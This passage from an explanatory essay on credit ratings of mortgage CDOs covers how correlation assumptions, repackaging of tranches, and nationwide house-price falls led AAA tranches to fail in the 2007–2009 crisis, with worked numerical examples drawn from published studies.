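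MacKenzie doubts that Fitch's figure, which looks much stricter than the others, was stricter in practice. S&P's program originally drew one set of hidden variables for a CDO's whole life. Fitch's drew a new set every year, apparently independent of the last, so a bond that barely survived a terrible year was at no greater risk the next year. This breaks up long downturns, so Fitch's program needed a higher correlation to produce the same number of joint defaults.

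In a rough calculation for bonds with a 5% chance of default spread evenly over five years, an asset correlation of 0.55 applied in five separate yearly draws produces the same default correlation as about 0.40 applied in a single draw. This conversion removes more than half of the gap between Fitch and S&P. The rest is hard to interpret, because S&P also raised default probabilities when it tested a tranche for AAA. Fitch's choice had little influence, because its share of CDO ratings fell from around 65% before 2004 to around 15% in 2006 and 2007, while S&P and Moody's each rated between 85% and 95% of all CDOs.

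When Moody's changed its method, its figure for two subprime bonds issued a year apart went from 14% to 27%. These figures can't be compared directly, because the 14% is a default correlation and the 27% is an asset correlation. For bonds with a 5% chance of default, an asset correlation of 0.27 produces a default correlation of about 0.085, so Moody's had lowered its estimate of how often a pair of these bonds would default together. But when Witt compared the methods using the same default correlations, the new copula method gave much higher expected losses for Aaa tranches than the old binomial method did. Whether the new method was stricter overall therefore depends on the CDO.

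Accounts of how Moody's used the new correlations differ. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's staff found that Moody's ran a copula simulation only for CDOs with a fixed pool. If a manager could still trade bonds, Moody's modeled the pool as a set of identical, correlated bonds, with limits on the pool's average features. The manager then had to use Moody's model to check the correlation of the bonds bought. This method resembles Witt's correlated binomial, but Witt testified that Moody's did not adopt that model for mortgage CDOs. The staff drew on a paper that Moody's published in September 2005, the month Witt left the CDO group, so their account is probably more reliable for later practice. In that paper, Moody's noted that modeling correlation explicitly produced a loss distribution with fatter tails than the old binomial method did, which mattered most for CDOs concentrated in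 one sector.

The rating agencies assumed an asset correlation of about 0.3 for most mortgage CDOs. One of MacKenzie's interviewees said that a figure of 0.5 would have made CDOs of mezzanine mortgage bonds uneconomic. The one-factor model supports this. Suppose each bond in a large pool has a 2% chance of default and repays 40% after a default. A senior tranche with 24% of the pool below it then loses money if more than 40% of the bonds default. The chance of that is 0.04% at a correlation of 0.3 and 0.4% at 0.5. With Fitch's ten-year default rate for AAA bonds, 0.19%, as the limit, the tranche would qualify for a AAA rating at a correlation of 0.3 but not at 0.5.

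The AAA ratings also depended on the assumed chance of default and the amount recovered afterward. With a 5% chance of default and no recovery, the tranche in this example would lose money 2.7% of the time at a correlation of 0.3. The agencies assumed that mortgage bonds defaulted less often than company bonds with the same rating and repaid more when they did. The default records available at the time seemed to justify both assumptions.

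### Why 0.3 looked cautious

S&P's figure seems to have come from its earlier method for company debt. Before 2001, S&P rated CDOs much as it rated mortgage bonds. It raised the default probabilities to reflect a downturn, then treated defaults as independent. It allowed for concentration by lowering the ratings of all the debt in any industry that made up more than 8% of the pool. When S&P switched to the copula, it set the correlation between companies in the same industry at 0.3, partly because this produced ratings similar to those under the old rule. It then used 0.3 for mortgage bonds from the same sector.

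MacKenzie's sources disagree about whether S&P also derived the mortgage figure from data. A paper by Francis Parisi of S&P implies that it did, while an interviewee recalled that the agency tried but had too little data for a reliable estimate. So few mortgage bonds had defaulted that there was no record comparable to S&P's data on company debt, which covered 9,740 companies and 1,386 defaults from 1981 to 2003, according to GlobalCapital. Mortgage bonds also had no share prices, and standard tranches linked to subprime bonds did not exist until February 2007. Moody's therefore used its own past upgrades and downgrades, which were more common than defaults.

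The wish to win business from banks, which paid for the ratings and could choose among agencies, doesn't easily explain why S&P chose a correlation of 0.3 within sectors in 2001. Subprime bonds then typically made up only 30% to 40% of a mortgage CDO's pool, so the correlation between sectors mattered at least as much as the correlation within them. S&P set the correlation between sectors at 0.1, above the 0.04 to 0.06 that Moody's later estimated from rating changes. For a large pool spread evenly over three sectors, S&P's figures give an average correlation of about 0.17. As CDOs filled up with subprime bonds, the average moved toward 0.3, and the correlation within sectors affected it far more than when S&P chose the figure.

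The best available measurement suggested that 0.3 was, if anything, too high. Parisi calculated how closely losses on different pools of American home loans had moved together from 1995 to 2002, and found an average correlation of 0.06. This differs from an asset correlation between bonds, because losses on a whole pool vary smoothly, while a thin bond can go from no loss to total loss within a narrow range of pool losses. Even so, an analyst who saw 0.06 had little reason to think 0.3 was recklessly low.

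The problem with the data is that house prices kept rising in the years it covered. Those years included a recession, and subprime delinquencies doubled within six months in 2000 and stayed high for two years. But because prices were rising, borrowers in trouble could often sell their homes for more than they owed, and lenders recovered more when they did foreclose. Excess spread and the other protection were generally enough to keep even the BBB bonds from taking losses.

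A correlation measured while the shared factor barely moves will be too low. Suppose that each pool's losses depend on a national factor and on a part specific to that pool, and that the true correlation over a long period is ρ. If the national factor varies only *s* times as much as usual during the years studied, the correlation in the data will be

measured correlation = ρ*s*² / (ρ*s*² + 1 − ρ)

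If the true correlation is 0.3 and the national factor varies two fifths as much as usual, the measured correlation is about 0.06. A true correlation of 0.6 gives almost the same result if the factor varies a fifth as much as usual. Analysts therefore could not tell from the measured 0.06 whether 0.3 was cautious or far too low. The answer depended on how much house prices could move in a worse period, and the data contained no such period.

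Moody's correlations for other assets suggest that recent experience strongly influenced these numbers. In the 2005 figures that Witt reports, Moody's assigned a correlation of 0.47 to bonds backed by loans on manufactured homes, which had suffered large losses earlier in the decade, and 0.27 to subprime bonds, which had not yet suffered such losses. Witt accepts that the correlations should have been higher but argues that this would have been hard to defend at the time, because the agency treated past data as "the only unassailable objective source of information."

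MacKenzie found almost no outside criticism of the 0.3 correlation S&P assumed between mortgage bonds, though S&P's assumption of zero correlation between companies in different industries drew sharp criticism. The nearest thing to a warning was a 2003 article by the securitization analyst Mark Adelson, who argued that existing methods understated correlation and overlooked how it can rise in a downturn. Adelson did not focus on the correlation between bonds from the same sector. One of his hypothetical pools had a correlation of 0.6, but his examples of higher correlation ran from 0.25 to 0.4, a range that includes S&P's 0.3.

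In 2004 Cowan and Cowan studied a large portfolio of home loans from an anonymous subprime lender. *Inferring Default Correlation from Equity Return Correlation* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2008) reports that they found substantially higher default correlations between these loans than between commercial bonds and loans, and higher correlations for loans with worse credit ratings. These results should have raised doubts about applying a correlation from company debt to mortgages, especially for CDOs built on the riskiest ones.

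But the study could not have supplied the correlation that the CDO software needed. It covered a single lender, whose loans shared the same lending standards, and it measured correlation between loans rather than between bonds. The mathematics may also partly explain the pattern, because the same asset correlation produces a higher default correlation for riskier loans.

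## How repackaging mortgage bonds multiplied errors about correlation

The CDO teams at the rating agencies treated mortgage bonds much like company bonds, but pooling reduces risk far less for mortgage bonds. A company can fail through its own mistakes while other companies do well, and a pool of 100 companies averages out most of this company-specific risk. A mortgage bond is already backed by a pool of loans, which averages out the illnesses and job losses of thousands of borrowers. The remaining risk comes mostly from events that affect all the borrowers at once, such as a fall in national house prices, and pooling the bonds again can't remove it.

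### Diversification counted twice

In *CDOs and Systematic Risk* (2009), Krahnen and Wilde used a one-factor model to compare tranches with ordinary bonds. They simulated a pool of 10,000 loans with an asset correlation of 0.15. Each loan had a 7.63% chance of default over ten years, the historical rate for BBB companies in Moody's records. They divided the pool into tranches so that each had the same default risk as a company bond with the same rating. The BBB tranche and a single loan therefore both defaulted 7.63% of the time, but differed greatly in how much they depended on the economy.

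Under the one-factor formula, about 6% of the loans default in the median state and the BBB tranche loses nothing. In a one-in-100 bad state, 28% of the loans default, and the BBB tranche is practically certain to default because all of its defaults fall in the worst 7.63% of states. In that bad state, a CDO holding 100 of the loans would have about 28 defaults, while a CDO holding 100 such tranches, from separate pools that share the same factor, would have 100.

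According to MacKenzie, the two-stage rating process gave credit for diversification twice. The mortgage team gave a bond a high rating partly because its loans were spread over many borrowers and regions. The CDO team then assumed a modest correlation between the bonds, about 0.3, and gave most of the CDO a higher rating than the bonds in it, largely because of the same diversification. Market participants justified both steps by pointing out that, since the Great Depression, house prices had fallen sharply only in particular regions. That was a reason to trust a geographically mixed mortgage bond, but a poor reason to think a CDO was even safer, because the bonds in it were already about as mixed as lenders could make them.

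### A hundred loans, pooled twice

An example from Robert Pozen's book *Too Big to Save*, which the economics blog post Marginal Revolution's *The Dark Magic of Structured Finance* (2010) works through, shows what a second round of pooling achieves if every default is independent. A pool holds 100 loans, each with a 5% chance of default, and one of its tranches fails if ten or more of them default. The binomial formula gives the probability:

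1 − Σ C(100, *i*) × 0.05^*i* × 0.95^(100 − *i*), summed over *i* = 0 to 9, = 2.82%

If a CDO holds 100 such tranches from 100 separate pools, it can issue a new tranche that fails if ten or more of them fail. The same formula, with 2.82% in place of 5%, gives the new tranche a 0.05% chance of failing.

If the true risk of each loan is 6%, the first tranche fails 7.75% of the time and the CDO tranche fails 24.7% of the time. An error of one percentage point in the loans' risk multiplies the CDO tranche's risk by about 450.

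Each round of pooling narrows the range of likely outcomes, so a small shift in the average can push the pool's losses past the point where a tranche fails. If each loan has a 5% chance of default, an average of 2.8 of the CDO's 100 tranches will fail, and ten failures would be 4.3 standard deviations above that average. If the chance is 6%, the average rises to 7.75, and ten failures would be only 0.8 standard deviations above it.

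Waldmann, in *Find the Mistake*, objected that these figures hold only if defaults are independent and that the example uses an unusually sensitive tranche. The calculation supports the second point. A tranche that fails at 12 or more defaults fails 0.4% of the time when each loan's default risk is 5% and 1.7% of the time when it is 6%, and a CDO tranche built from 100 such tranches is practically riskless in both cases. With a cutoff of eight defaults, the CDO tranche fails most of the time in both cases. Waldmann considered underestimating correlation the more important error, because correlation affects how much borrowers' total payments can vary.

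The table compares the two errors for the original CDO tranche and for a more senior one. The last two rows keep each first-layer tranche's risk at 2.82% but use the one-factor model to link the tranches' failures.

| Assumption | CDO tranche that fails at 10 or more failures | CDO tranche that fails at 25 or more failures |
|---|---|---|
| Loan risk 5%, all independent | 0.05% | practically zero |
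| Loan risk 6%, all independent | 24.7% | practically zero |
| Loan risk 5%, asset correlation 0.3 between first-layer tranches | 7.5% | 0.9% |
| Loan risk 5%, asset correlation 0.8 between first-layer tranches | 7.0% | 3.7% |

The error in loan risk does more damage to the lower tranche, but only correlation endangers the senior one, and senior tranches made up most of a mortgage CDO. Waldmann's argument that the sensitive band of tranches was too small to matter is weaker because CDO managers bought heavily from that band.

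### Coval, Jurek and Stafford's simulation

Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds, with defaults correlated within each pool but independent between pools. Each bond had a 5% chance of defaulting over five years and repaid half if it did. In every pool, a junior tranche took losses up to 6% of the pool's value, a mezzanine tranche took the next 6%, and a senior tranche took the rest. They then pooled the 40 mezzanine tranches and divided this second pool at the same 6% and 12% thresholds.

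They set the correlation between bonds in the same pool at 0.20 and rated each tranche by comparing its failure rate with Fitch's figures for company bonds. The table shows how the ratings, without their plus and minus signs, changed when they raised either the correlation or the default risk.

| Tranche | Baseline | Correlation 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | Default risk 7.5% | 10% | 12.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
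| First layer, mezzanine | BBB | BB | B | B | B | CCC | CC |
| First layer, senior | AAA | A | BBB | BB | AAA | A | BBB |
| Second layer, mezzanine | AAA | B | C | CC | BBB | below the scale | below the scale |
| Second layer, senior | AAA | AAA | AAA | AA | AAA | AAA | B |

The second-layer mezzanine tranche is the most fragile. A rise in default risk from 5% to 7.5%, which leaves the underlying bonds in the BB range, lowers this tranche's rating from AAA to BBB. At 10%, the tranche loses half of its expected payoff. Raising the correlation from 0.20 to 0.60 reduces its expected payoff by 25%.

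The published baseline does not fit an asset correlation of 0.20, however. Each default costs a pool 0.5% of its value, so the junior tranche loses money after one default, the mezzanine tranche after 13 and the senior tranche after 25. The one-factor formula, with *p* at 5%, gives the default rate at each value of *M*. The chance of at least *k* defaults is the binomial probability of *k* or more defaults among 100 bonds at that rate, averaged over the normal distribution of *M*. Numerical integration gives these results:

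| | Junior tranche loses money | Mezzanine tranche loses money | Senior tranche loses money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published baseline | 97.52% | 2.07% | about 0% |
| Asset correlation 0.04 | 97.5% | 2.1% | below 0.01% |
| Asset correlation 0.20 | 85% | 9.4% | 1.3% |
| Asset correlation 0.50 (a default correlation of 0.20) | 56% | 12% | 5% |

The published figures match an asset correlation of 0.04, which is 0.20 squared. The simulation probably used 0.20 as the factor loading, the weight √ρ that multiplies *M*, rather than as ρ itself. The rating changes fit this explanation too. If 0.40, 0.60 and 0.80 are also loadings, the asset correlations are 0.16, 0.36 and 0.64, and the first-layer senior tranche fails 0.8%, 3.6% and 6.3% of the time. By Fitch's default rates, these failure rates correspond to A, BBB and BB, the ratings that Coval and colleagues report.

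If the true asset correlation were 0.20, the "AAA" senior tranche would have a 1.3% chance of failing within five years, more than ten times the AAA rate in Fitch's figures. In the second layer, about four of the 40 underlying mezzanine tranches would fail on average. By a rough calculation, the second layer's own mezzanine tranche, AAA in the published baseline, would lose money about a quarter of the time.

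The correction strengthens the argument that repackaged tranches are fragile, because their AAA ratings depend on the loans defaulting almost independently. It does not show that the agencies misrated real deals in this way, since an agency that assumed a correlation of 0.20 would have required more than 12% protection below the senior tranche.

### When the pools share a factor

In the simulation, the second-layer senior tranche keeps its AAA rating until default risk reaches 12.5%, because the 40 pools are treated as independent. *Credit Ratings and the Securitization of Subprime Mortgages* (Hull, 2010) describes a model, developed by Hull and Alan White, that drops this assumption. Loans in the same pool have an asset correlation of ρ. A fraction α of this correlation comes from a factor common to all pools, and the rest comes from a factor specific to each pool, such as a regional economy.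 Two loans in different pools therefore have an asset correlation of αρ. Coval and colleagues' simulation is the case where α is zero.

The correlation between two mortgage bonds follows from this model. In a large pool, the borrowers' private risks average out, and a thin bond defaults when

√α × *N* + √(1 − α) × *R*

falls below some threshold, where *N* is the common factor and *R* is the pool's own. Both are independent standard normal variables. Two pools have only *N* in common, so the correlation between their sums is α. The asset correlation between the bonds is therefore α, whatever the value of ρ.

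Weakly linked loans can thus produce strongly linked bonds. Suppose the asset correlation is 0.10 between two loans in the same pool and 0.08 between two loans in different pools. Knowing that one borrower has defaulted then gives a lender little information about whether another will. But α is 0.08/0.10, or 0.8, so two bonds backed by different pools of such loans have an asset correlation of 0.8.

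In this model, the agencies' figure of about 0.3 implies that only 30% of the correlation among a pool's loans came from causes common to all pools. That might be reasonable for a CDO in which half the bonds are backed by mortgages in Florida and half by mortgages in California. Hull argues that α should be close to 1 for pools that already cover the whole country.

Hull and White calculated how much protection an AAA tranche of a mortgage CDO would need to keep its risk of loss below 0.1%. The CDO held 100 bonds, each absorbing losses between 4% and 5% of its own loan pool. The table shows their Gaussian model's results when 5% of the loans default on average and each default costs 25% of the debt.

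| Asset correlation of loans in a pool (ρ) | α of 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 5.3% | 16.1% | 36.2% | 66.3% | 98.3% |
| 0.20 | 14.5% | 37.9% | 69.1% | 95.2% | 99.9% |

The first row is the fairer test because, by the one-factor formula, its bonds lose money about 1.3% of the time, reasonably close to the 1.8% five-year default rate of BBB companies. Bonds in the second row lose money 4.6% of the time, which is too risky for BBB. Even in the first row, the 24% of protection in the IMF's typical mortgage CDO is enough for an AAA rating only if α is below about 0.35. With α at 0.95, almost none of the CDO qualifies for that rating.

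Hull also describes the limiting case, in which α is 1 and the bonds are extremely thin. Either every bond in the CDO survives intact or every bond loses everything, so the order in which the CDO's investors bear losses makes no difference. All its tranches should therefore have the same BBB rating as the bonds.

AAA mortgage bonds from the first round of pooling do much better on the same test. They need 6.0% protection at a ρ of 0.10 and 9.6% at 0.20, and real deals typically provided 15% to 25%. These requirements assume a loss of 25 cents per dollar on each default, but the GSAMP deal's first losses averaged 43.6 cents. At that loss rate, the requirement at a ρ of 0.20 rises to about 17%, still below the deal's 20.65%. Hull and White (2010), in *The Risk of Tranches Created from Mortgages*, conclude that the AAA ratings of mortgage bonds were "not totally unreasonable" but that the AAA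 ratings of CDOs built from BBB bonds had no justification.

Banks often turned $100 of subprime mortgages into close to $90 of AAA securities once they had repackaged the lower tranches. Hull regards this as a warning sign in itself, because a bank could not have created that much AAA debt directly from the loans. If mixing regions or types of loan reduces risk, a bank can get that benefit by mixing them in the first pool, without a second layer.

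### Looking through to the loans

An agency could have avoided counting diversification twice by modeling the loans beneath a CDO's bonds, an approach market participants called a "drilldown." MacKenzie learned of one attempt, made around 2006 by some CDO specialists at one of the agencies out of what one of them called "intellectual curiosity." They applied Vasicek's one-factor model to pools of mortgages and found that a loan correlation between 0.3 and 0.4 best reproduced the bonds' usual ratings. They then distributed the simulated losses at random among separate mortgage deals and recorded how often, and how badly, each BBB bond failed. The simulated correlation between pairs of bonds was about 0.8.

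The specialists never wrote up the result. Mortgage CDOs were not their responsibility at the time, and they knew their method was simplistic. The evidence for the episode is an interview, and MacKenzie names neither the people nor the agency.

Much of the high figure also comes from the model itself. Vasicek's model has a single factor, so using it amounted to setting α to 1, and only the random distribution of losses kept the bonds from failing almost exactly together. The specialists' result is therefore weak evidence that American mortgages really shared one dominant factor. It does show that the correlation of 0.3 between bonds depended on large differences between pools, which someone would have had to demonstrate.

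The choice between the two numbers would have determined the ratings. In the earlier example of bonds with a 2% chance of default, the senior tranche loses money 0.04% of the time at an asset correlation of 0.3. At 0.8, that rises to 1.5%, close to the bonds' own 2% risk and about eight times Fitch's ten-year default rate for AAA.

Goldman Sachs began modeling mortgage CDOs in a broadly similar way around 2006, though it fitted its model to the interest the bonds paid rather than to their ratings. The results seem to have been much gloomier than those of the two-stage method. MacKenzie could not establish whether they influenced the bank's decision late that year to sell or hedge its mortgage positions.

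The mortgage team's methods would probably have produced an equally bleak result. In the AAA stress scenario worked through earlier for the GSAMP deal, losses of 17.4% wiped out every tranche rated A+ or lower. A CDO that owned the BBB bonds of many such deals would receive almost nothing in that scenario, so even its top tranches would fail. MacKenzie found no case of anyone running this test on a whole CDO. It would have required merging the loan records of many deals and tracing the cash through every layer, which was very slow when CDOs also owned pieces of other CDOs. The analysts would also have had to start again whenever a manager replaced a bond.

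The agencies did analyze the underlying debts for one similar product, the CDO-squared, whose pool consisted of tranches of corporate CDOs. Their CDO groups merged all the company debts beneath those tranches and ran the copula software on the combined pool. This method counted diversification only once and accounted for companies whose debts appeared in several of the CDOs. The stricter ratings left less profit in repackaging, and the market for CDO-squareds stayed far smaller than the one for mortgage CDOs.

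The agencies earned fees from both products, so MacKenzie takes the contrast as evidence that the division of labor mattered as well as the fees. A single group rated every layer of a CDO-squared, while two groups split the work on mortgage CDOs, and one interviewee recalled very poor communication between them. The comparison is suggestive but imperfect, because merging lists of companies is also much easier than merging the records of many thousands of home loans.

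Moody's later changed its method for CDOs of this kind. In its current methodology, Moody's (2024) warns that a small shift in the quality of the underlying assets can greatly change the ratings. To allow for this, it multiplies a mortgage bond's default probability by two, or by six if the bond is rated Aaa. The corresponding multipliers for tranches of mortgage CDOs are four and 12. For a uniform pool, such as one containing only American mortgage bonds, its analysts may instead model the mortgages loan by loan and apply the resulting cash flows to the CDO.

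## Falling house prices as a shock common to all the loans

Home loans from different parts of the United States share one large risk, a nationwide fall in house prices. The S&P/Case-Shiller national index fell by about 27% between its peak in 2006 and its low in early 2012. A fall that large affects even borrowers whose personal troubles are unrelated, because it takes away their usual ways of avoiding default.

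### How a price fall turns misfortune into default

A borrower who loses a job can often avoid default if the house is worth more than the loan, either by selling the house to repay the debt or by refinancing, which means replacing the loan with a new one. When prices fall far enough, a sale no longer covers the debt, and lenders refuse to refinance a loan that exceeds the value of the house.

If a house bought for $200,000 with a $180,000 loan falls 27% in value, it is worth $146,000, and the owner would need another $34,000 in cash to sell it and clear the debt. The lender would also lose more if the owner defaulted. If a forced sale, after legal costs, brings in 25% less than the market value, the lender recovers $150,000 at the original price and loses 17% of the loan. After the fall, it recovers $109,500 and loses 39%.

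Suppose that a fifth of the borrowers in a large pool of such loans run into financial trouble over several years, whatever happens to house prices. If prices hold up and four out of five of these borrowers sell or refinance, 4% of the loans default and the pool loses 0.7%. If prices fall by 27% and all of these borrowers default, the pool loses 7.8%. The pool's losses are about 12 times as high in the second case, even though job losses and illnesses are no more common and no more closely linked.

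Some borrowers were at risk even without any misfortune, because many subprime loans had a low "teaser" interest rate that rose after the first few years, and borrowers often counted on refinancing before then. The bonds could run into trouble even while house prices were still rising. *Collateral Damage* (Cordell, Huang and Williams, 2012) cites a 2005 analysis by the investment bank Lehman Brothers, which concluded that new BBB subprime bonds risked a downgrade if house price growth slowed to 5%.

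People who bought near the peak were the most exposed, because they had no earlier gains to offset the fall. Ospina and Uhlig (2018), in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, found this pattern when they compared mortgage bonds whose loans came from different states. A bond lost another 0.53% of its principal for each extra percentage point that prices fell between 2006 and 2009, and 0.18% less for each extra point that prices had risen between 2000 and 2006. These effects disappeared when they allowed every state its own average loss, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of house prices from the effects of other differences between states, such as unemployment.

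### Why regional diversification looked safe

The housing slumps of the 1980s and early 1990s mostly stayed in the regions where they began, such as California and the Northeast. Miles (2015) found that the correlation between house prices in different regions was often low and sometimes negative. A lender with loans all over the country would have come through those slumps fairly well. The same study found that these correlations rose dramatically in the downturn that followed the boom of the 2000s.

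In *Can Metropolitan Housing Risk be Diversified?*, Cotter, Gabriel and Roll (2012) measured how far national conditions drove local house prices. For each of 384 metropolitan areas, they related quarterly price changes to the same national factors, including employment, interest rates, stock prices and consumer sentiment. They did this over a moving 20-quarter window and recorded the share of the variation that the factors explained. The average share rose from about 70% in 2000 to 83% in 2010. In California it rose from about 75% in 2000 to nearly 95% in 2008, then fell to about 75% after the crash.

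The rise in the measure is better evidence than its level. Cotter and colleagues list at least twelve factors, and with only 20 quarters in each window, an unadjusted measure would average about 63% even for prices unrelated to all of them. This problem affects every window, so it does not easily explain an upward trend.

National factors can explain most of the price changes in two areas even if prices there don't move together. Higher oil prices, for example, might raise house prices in Houston and lower them in Detroit, so a lender could still reduce its risk by lending in both. This may be why national factors already appeared to explain most local price changes in 2000, even though the correlations between regions had often been low. But Cotter and colleagues simulated portfolios of housing in different areas and found that the portfolios' risk rose sharply during the boom, along with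 the share of price changes that national factors explained.

*Can Housing Risk Be Diversified?* (Cotter, Gabriel and Roll, 2014), the published version of the study, covers 401 areas and links the upward trend during the boom to easier lending standards and the rapid growth of private mortgage securities. If that link is causal, the securities helped weaken the regional diversification they relied on. Lenders across the country were relaxing their standards at the same time and selling loans to the same buyers. They had not done this during the earlier regional slumps, so an accurate historical record could still be a poor guide to the loans of 2006.

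### Common shock, contagion and frailty

A common shock is one event that raises the failure probability of every member of a group at once, as the national fall in house prices did for mortgages. The shared factor in the Gaussian copula can represent such a shock.

Contagion means that one failure makes further failures more likely. When a bank sells a foreclosed house cheaply, it adds to the homes on the market and lowers the price neighbors can get for theirs. Some neighbors who could have paid off their loans by selling no longer can. If every 100 defaults cause 30 more, those 30 cause another nine, and so on, for a total of about 143. If every 100 cause 60 more, the total is 250.

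Contagion is hard to tell apart from a common shock. Cotter and colleagues found that price changes in San Francisco tended to come before those in many other northern California communities, which they classify as contagion. But the same pattern would appear if all these places responded to one cause and the smaller markets did so more slowly. Prices in and around Los Angeles moved almost in step.

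In June 2007, Merrill Lynch seized $850 million of mortgage CDO tranches from two failing hedge funds run by the investment bank Bear Stearns, and found that it could sell them only at about 20% of their face value. According to MacKenzie, this forced other owners around the world to reconsider what their own CDOs were worth. Accounting rules required banks to record losses based on market prices. Critics of these rules argue that the recorded losses helped shut down subprime lending, so borrowers whose teaser rates were ending could no longer refinance. On this view, the low prices helped to cause the defaults they predicted. Defenders reply that the rules only revealed real losses sooner.

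Frailty is an unobserved risk factor that is shared and can be detected only through clustered failures. *Frailty Correlated Default* (Duffie, Eckner and colleagues, 2009) gives the documentation of subprime loans as an example. If borrowers and brokers across the country overstated incomes, every pool was riskier than its records indicated, for the same reason. An analyst who knew house prices and unemployment exactly would still have seen more defaults than expected in all the pools at once.

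Frailty can look like contagion because one failure may reveal a problem that others share. The collapses of the energy company Enron and the telecommunications company WorldCom exposed false accounting that other companies might also have been using. This gave investors a reason to raise their estimates of other companies' default risk, even though the collapses hadn't made those companies' accounts false.

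The three causes have different consequences for a model. If the only link is a common shock that analysts can measure, they can include it as a factor and treat defaults as otherwise independent. With frailty, defaults remain correlated after analysts account for everything they can measure, but would be independent if analysts could also observe the hidden factor. With contagion, defaults would remain correlated even then, because each default changes the risk of the others.

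### Evidence of hidden links between company defaults

Researchers have tested for these hidden links mainly in companies, which have longer default records than mortgage bonds. Das, Duffie and colleagues (2007), in *Common Failings*, studied 2,770 American nonfinancial companies from 1979 to 2004, of which 495 defaulted. They estimated each company's default risk over time from four variables:

- how far its assets exceeded its debts, relative to how much the value of the assets fluctuated
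- its stock return over the past year
- the interest rate on three-month US government debt
- the past year's return on the S&P 500 stock index

They then divided the 25 years into periods that each had the same number of predicted defaults, such as eight, so the periods were shorter when default risk was higher. If companies default independently once the four variables are known, the number of defaults per period should follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. With eight expected defaults, the standard deviation should be about 2.8.

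The number of defaults varied so much between periods that Das and colleagues could reject independence for all five period lengths they tried, from two expected defaults to ten. For every length except the shortest, periods with many defaults also tended to follow one another. To reproduce the clustering, they had to add an asset correlation of 0.01 to 0.04 to the correlation that the four variables already produced. Another study had estimated the total asset correlation at about 0.14 for companies in different sectors and 0.20 for companies in the same sector, so the four variables seem to account for most of the correlation.

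The remainder can still matter for a senior tranche. In the one-factor model, if each loan has a 5% chance of default, raising the asset correlation from 0.15 to 0.19 doubles the chance that more than 24% of the loans in a large pool default, from 0.5% to 1.0%.

The test can't show whether the extra clustering came from contagion, from frailty or from a measurable variable that the model left out. Das and colleagues found mild evidence that growth in industrial production was one such variable. Including it weakened the results slightly but did not reverse them.

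Duffie and Das's co-author Leandro Saita later worked with others on a model that included the hidden factor directly. In this 2009 model, a company's default rate at a given time is

λ = exp(*a* + *b* × *V* + *c* × *U* + *Y* + *Z*)

*V* stands for measurable economic conditions and *U* for measurable features of the company. *Z* is a hidden feature of the company, and *Y* is a hidden factor that affects all companies and changes over time. Duffie and colleagues inferred *Y* from the timing of defaults. Whenever more companies defaulted than *V* and *U* predicted, the estimate of *Y* rose, and so did the estimated risk of every surviving company.

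From 1986 to 1991, defaults stayed above the level the measured variables predicted, and in the mid-1990s they stayed below it. *Y* changed the average default rate by a factor of two or more between its lowest and highest points.

The hidden factor had a much larger effect on extreme losses. Duffie and colleagues took the 1,813 companies active in their data at the start of 1998 and calculated how many might default over the next five years. With the hidden factor included, the model gave a 5% chance of more than 216 defaults and a 1% chance of more than 265. The actual number was 195, which was bad but not extraordinary under this model. Without the hidden factor, the chance of reaching 195 was negligible. On their test portfolios, conventional methods underestimated extreme losses by about a factor of ten.

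This was not a pure forecast, because the data used to fit the model ran through 2004 and included the defaults being predicted. The reasoning behind the result is still sound. A hidden factor can get worse during the five years, and nobody knows how bad it already is at the start. Both uncertainties affect all the companies at once, and they contributed about equally to the risk of extreme losses. Luo, Tang and Wang (2009) ran simulations with this frailty model in *A Little Knowledge Is A Dangerous Thing* and concluded that misspecified models and short data histories explain part of the mispricing of CDOs.

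Rating agencies seem to have underestimated these links even after the crisis. In *Debt correlations in the wake of the financial crisis*, Nickerson and Griffin (2017) examined collateralized loan obligations (CLOs), which are CDOs built from company loans. Allowing for both measurable risk factors and frailty, they estimated a default correlation of 0.12, whereas the agencies had assumed 0.01 before the crisis and 0.03 after it. Nickerson and Griffin calculate that CLOs' credit risk was therefore 26% higher than estimated.

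The gap is largest for senior tranches. In the one-factor model, if each loan has a 5% chance of default, the chance that more than 24% of a large pool defaults rises from practically zero at a default correlation of 0.01 to 0.2% at 0.03 and 3.5% at 0.12. The 0.12 estimate is for company loans, so it can't be applied directly to mortgages, but it suggests that the agencies' problem with correlation went beyond housing.

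### What the mortgage securities lost

By the end of 2009, 15.6% of subprime mortgages were in foreclosure and the borrowers on another 25.3% had missed payments. For all American home loans, the figures were 4.6% and 10.4%. Falling house prices contributed to this, as did the sharp rise in unemployment since 2007 and lenders' lowering of their standards in the years before the crisis.

MacKenzie compares the three-year default probabilities that S&P's CDO software used in June 2006 with what had happened by July 2009 to the subprime bonds issued from 2005 to 2007. The table shows five of the ten ratings.

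| Rating | Assumed three-year default rate | Actual default rate by July 2009 | Actual divided by assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.008% | 0.10% | 12 |
| AA | 0.042% | 8.16% | 190 |
| A | 0.088% | 29.21% | 330 |
| BBB | 0.488% | 56.10% | 115 |
| BBB- | 0.881% | 66.67% | 76 |

These figures come from one very bad period, whereas the assumed rates were averages over good and bad periods. If a strong common factor drives defaults, an average can be right even if nearly all the defaults come in a few years. But if the BBB bonds' defaults had been close to independent, it would have been impossible for more than half of the bonds to default within a few years.

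The CDOs that owned such bonds failed in large numbers. Most CDO contracts define an "event of default", which typically occurs when downgrades and losses reduce the value of the pool below the face value of the AAA tranches. The most senior investors can then take all the cash or sell the pool. MacKenzie reports such events in about 30% of the mortgage CDOs issued in 2005, over 40% of those from the first half of 2006, over 70% from the second half and over 80% from 2007. By March 2010, 418 CDOs with a total face value of $371.6 billion had had an event of default, and nearly all of them were mortgage CDOs.

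Cordell and colleagues identified 727 mortgage CDOs issued between 1999 and 2007, totaling $641 billion. They added up the losses recorded by March 2011 and estimated the rest from the value of the remaining assets. Write-downs came to $420 billion, or 65% of the amount issued, and 71% of these had happened by March 2011. CDOs issued up to 2003 lost 20% to 29%, those from 2004 lost 44%, and those from 2007 lost 84%. The safest AAA tranches lost an average of 55% and the junior AAA tranches 80%. Tranches with lower ratings lost more than 90%.

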